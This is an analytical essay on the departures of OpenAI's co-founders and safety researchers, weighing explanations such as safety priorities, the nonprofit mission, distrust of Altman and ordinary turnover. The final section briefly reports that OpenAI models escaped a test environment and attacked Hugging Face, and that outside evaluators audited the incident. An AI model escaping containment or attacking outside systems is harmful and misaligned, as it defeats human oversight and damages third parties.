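Schulman left Anthropic in early February 2025, six months after his note and about five months after he started. Anthropic said only that he had decided to "pursue new opportunities", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end*. Schulman wrote that leaving had not been easy, because he had enjoyed the research environment and the people, but that he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". He thanked several colleagues by first name, including a Jan, presumably Leike.

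Schulman left Anthropic for Murati's new company, which became Thinking Machines Lab. Goldman (2025) reported the move in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint*, citing two people with knowledge of it, and wrote that Schulman's reasons for leaving Anthropic so soon were unclear. The startup had not yet announced a name or a clear product direction, but it was already hiring from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chatbot company Character AI.

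This second move makes the first one look less like a decision about safety. In August 2024 Schulman chose an employer for its work on alignment, but six months later he joined a company that was led by a former colleague and had told the public almost nothing about its plans. He may have been sincere in the note and still have found that he preferred building something new with people he knew. He has also stayed much longer this time. He was chief scientist at Thinking Machines in September 2026, when he appeared in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a podcast about whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

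The host asked for the most likely technical reason that the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Schulman replied that a new model often convinces people that AGI has arrived, and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He said this cycle might repeat more often than people expect, because research still gets stuck wherever the models' judgment is weak. He was answering a hypothetical question and may not have given up his 2024 forecast, but he no longer spoke as if he had only two or three years to solve alignment.

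## What observers concluded, and how well the evidence supports it

Observers drew four main conclusions from the departures. Some thought safety was becoming a lower priority at OpenAI. Others thought commercial goals were displacing the nonprofit mission, or that senior staff no longer trusted Altman. OpenAI's leaders and some analysts saw ordinary turnover in a fast-growing company with rich rivals. More than one of these conclusions can be true, because the founders may have left for different reasons and each may have had several.

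### Safety staff

The best evidence that safety was becoming a lower priority at OpenAI comes from departures among its safety staff rather than its founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety there and that only about 16 were left by August, as Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He thought the departures were a matter of "people sort of individually giving up". He blamed the company's turn towards products, and described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI.

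This estimate came from one person, who had left OpenAI four months before he gave it. He could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, and he said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record but gave no other number. Still, the estimate is better evidence about safety than the number of founders who left, because it covers the people who did safety work. Of the founders who left in 2024, only Sutskever and Schulman had done that work.

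Kokotajlo and his allies offered fewer specifics. He helped organise a public protest by current and former employees in June 2024, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges thin. His one specific complaint in the accompanying newspaper article was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Other critics doubted the exits mattered much. The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought that fears of AI threatening humanity were overblown and that AGI was decades away. Their argument has weakened as AI has advanced.

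Miles Brundage, who led work on OpenAI's readiness for AGI, also left in October, and the company moved his staff to other jobs, according to Fortune (2024). But the founders themselves added little evidence that safety concerns drove the exits. As of January 2025, Sutskever had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety (Nolan, 2025).

### The nonprofit mission

Musk is the best-known critic to argue that OpenAI abandoned its mission. When he first sued in early 2024, the company told its staff that it "categorically disagrees" with him (Metz, 2024). He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief that also accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025).

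The strongest support for this view came from OpenAI's plans in September 2024 to end the nonprofit's control and, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Hetzner, possibly give Altman 7 percent of the new company. At the trial, Musk's lawyer produced a 2017 entry from Brockman's journal that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) put the value of Brockman's stake by then at almost $30 billion. According to Axios's *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman answered that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

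This is much stronger evidence of how OpenAI changed than of why founders left. The journal belongs to a founder who stayed. No founder left in the four years after 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary and took Microsoft's first investment. Karpathy, Sutskever and Schulman all left before the September plans became news. They may have known about the plans, but none of them gave the plans as a reason for leaving.

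The verdict of 18 May 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, because neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed his claims as "untimely". The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

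### Trust in Altman

When Sutskever left, some reporters thought his position had become untenable. *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* (Moon, 2024) collected reports that Sutskever had not been in the office since the board crisis and that Pachocki had already taken over his duties. Kokotajlo had no inside knowledge of the leadership by then, but he said it felt as though Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since the crisis.

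The sworn evidence came two years later, and it is stronger than the evidence for the other explanations. Murati and Sutskever both described Altman as dishonest with his own executives. Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The lawyers questioning witnesses wanted to discredit him, so the witnesses had more occasion to discuss his character than OpenAI's safety work. But Sutskever had made the same charge in his 2023 memo, before any lawsuit.

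Distrust of Altman also fits the timing, since Sutskever left six months after the board crisis and Murati left ten months after it. But neither Karpathy nor Schulman is known to have complained about Altman's honesty. Of the three founders who left in 2024, Sutskever is the only one for whom distrust is well supported as a factor.

### Ordinary turnover

Altman presented the September resignations as amicable and uncoordinated, and some outsiders also saw little that was specific to OpenAI. The Information grouped Schulman's exit with those of other founders leaving companies across Silicon Valley. In *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024), Goldman reported that Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, said some of OpenAI's troubles were common in any startup growing that quickly. But Newman also saw "something endemic" inside the company and wondered whether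 it could "implode".

OpenAI's departing co-founders could raise money elsewhere. Sutskever's new company had raised $1 billion by September 2024, or $100 million per employee by Hetzner's calculation. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the loss of so many senior people should worry OpenAI's investors, and called its $150 billion valuation "absolutely insane". Events have not supported his warning about the business. By May 2026 OpenAI was heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars, according to Reuters (2026).

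### What the dates show

Three of OpenAI's co-founders left in 2024, half of those still there that January. The headline figure of eight gone out of eleven makes that year look worse than it was, because the other five had been gone for at least five years.

Counting founder-years (one founder at the company for one year) allows a rough comparison between 2024 and the years before it. The totals are approximate because some of the early exit dates are approximate.

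| Period | Founders at the start | Exits | Founder-years | Exits per founder-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to December 2018 | 11 | 6 | about 26 | 0.23 |
| 2019 to 2023 | 5 (6 after Karpathy's return) | 0 | about 26 | 0 |
| January to August 2024 | 6 | 3 | about 3 | about 1 |

After five years in which no founder left, founders left in 2024 at about four times the rate of the early years. If the three exits had fallen at random across the 29 founder-years since the start of 2019, the chance that all three would land in the last three founder-years would be (3/29)³, or about one in 900. Karpathy is a doubtful case because he had been back for less than a year. Excluding him leaves two exits in 28 founder-years and raises the chance to (3/28)², or about one in 90.

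Both calculations overstate the case, because they use a window chosen after the exits were known. But the cluster is still hard to attribute to chance. Something probably changed around the end of 2023, and the board crisis is the obvious possible cause. Another is the success of ChatGPT, which had made OpenAI's researchers far more valuable to investors and rivals. The dates aren't enough to distinguish between the two, but they do show that ordinary turnover explains the nine-year total well and the exits in those eight months poorly, unless the market for AI researchers changed very suddenly.

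### Founders at other companies

Anthropic has lost none of its founders. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, seven people left OpenAI to start it in January 2021, and all seven were still there when it filed to go public in October 2026. Its founders, like OpenAI's, are hard to count. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that the company's prospectus leaves an eighth person, Ben Mann, out of its "co-founders", though a spokesperson said it was "still fair" to call him one. He works there too, so counting him does not change the retention rate.

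At the other extreme, all eleven co-founders Musk recruited to xAI in 2023 have reportedly left, the last two in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). One of the eleven, Jimmy Ba, Kingma's co-author on the Adam optimizer, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands for better models. Before the last two left, Musk conceded that the company "wasn't built right", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*.

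Thinking Machines Lab started with six co-founders, all from OpenAI. Contrary Research lists them as Murati, Schulman, Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025 (Keegan, *Two cofounders leave Thinking Machines Lab to return to OpenAI*). By September 2026, he was leaving Meta too (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

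Weng, a former vice president for safety research at OpenAI, resigned from Thinking Machines in July 2026. She wrote that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". A day later, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on using AI to build better AI, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026). Her explanation may well be true, since helping to run a startup is a different job from doing research at a large company, but nobody could have predicted her return to OpenAI from it.

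| Company | Co-founders counted | Still there after about three years | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 2, or 3 if the OpenAI Foundation counts (December 2026) |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | 7 (October 2026) |
| xAI | 11, excluding Musk | 0 | 0 (since March 2026) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 6 | Not yet three years old | 2 (September 2026) |

Four companies are too few to establish a normal rate of founder loss, and they aren't independent cases. Musk and Schulman each appear twice, and the founders of Anthropic and Thinking Machines all came from OpenAI. A sound baseline would need many companies of similar age and the same definition of "founder" for each. The four can still show that losses like OpenAI's are neither unheard of nor inevitable for an AI company.

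Anthropic built its reputation on safety and kept all its founders, but this doesn't show that founders stay where safety comes first, because any of three other things could have kept them there. They had already chosen one another when they left OpenAI together. They hold nearly equal stakes, worth about $14 billion each at the last private share price. They also decide together how to cast a share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes.

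### What the leavers were free to say

Until late May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticise it. The company asked them to sign an exit agreement that banned them from disparaging it. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who saw the agreement, wrote that the ban lasted "for the rest of their lives", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

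Altman apologised the day after Piper's story appeared. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained company documents containing the equity terms and signed by Altman and other executives, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The signatures are evidence about trust because they make his denial harder to accept, although executives do sign papers they haven't read closely.

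On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. The release did not apply where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, so the exception may matter most for founders.

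Karpathy left in February and Sutskever on 14 May, while the old terms were still in force. There is no record of whether either of them signed, but their friendly posts are weak evidence of what they thought. Schulman wrote his note in August, ten weeks after the change, so his praise for OpenAI's leaders deserves more weight. The old terms did not silence everyone, since Leike made his complaints six days before OpenAI withdrew the terms.

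Sutskever's shares gave him a reason to speak well of OpenAI even if no contract required it. He testified in May 2026 that they were worth roughly $7 billion (Bloomberg, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). The stake also makes his criticism of Altman more credible, because he was criticizing the head of a company in which he held so much stock.

Sutskever and Murati said far more under oath than when they resigned, but their main specific safety allegation was about the review of GPT-4 Turbo. If the agreements had been hiding a serious safety scandal that drove the founders out, some sign of it should have come out in this testimony. The testimony doesn't rule one out, though, because the lawyers chose the questions.

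### Safety at OpenAI since then

Later events give the safety explanation some support, though OpenAI disputes the most damaging accounts. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied to the report, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for each area of risk all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now look after separate risks, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and disagree largely over whether that still amounts to a team.

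OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and told Fortune, without giving details, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that was auditing the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting and had failed to remove that access when she asked.

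Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking to the press. They wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and that board members and senior executives knew about it. They feared that the firings "may be used to justify ending OpenAI's work with METR". That has not happened. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements that place METR and three other outside assessors inside the company. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

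Outsiders have more formal access to OpenAI than they had in 2024, but some former safety staff say their ex-colleagues are now afraid to speak. Their complaint resembles the "chilling effect" that Kokotajlo described two years earlier, and it supports his account better than the founders' exits do.
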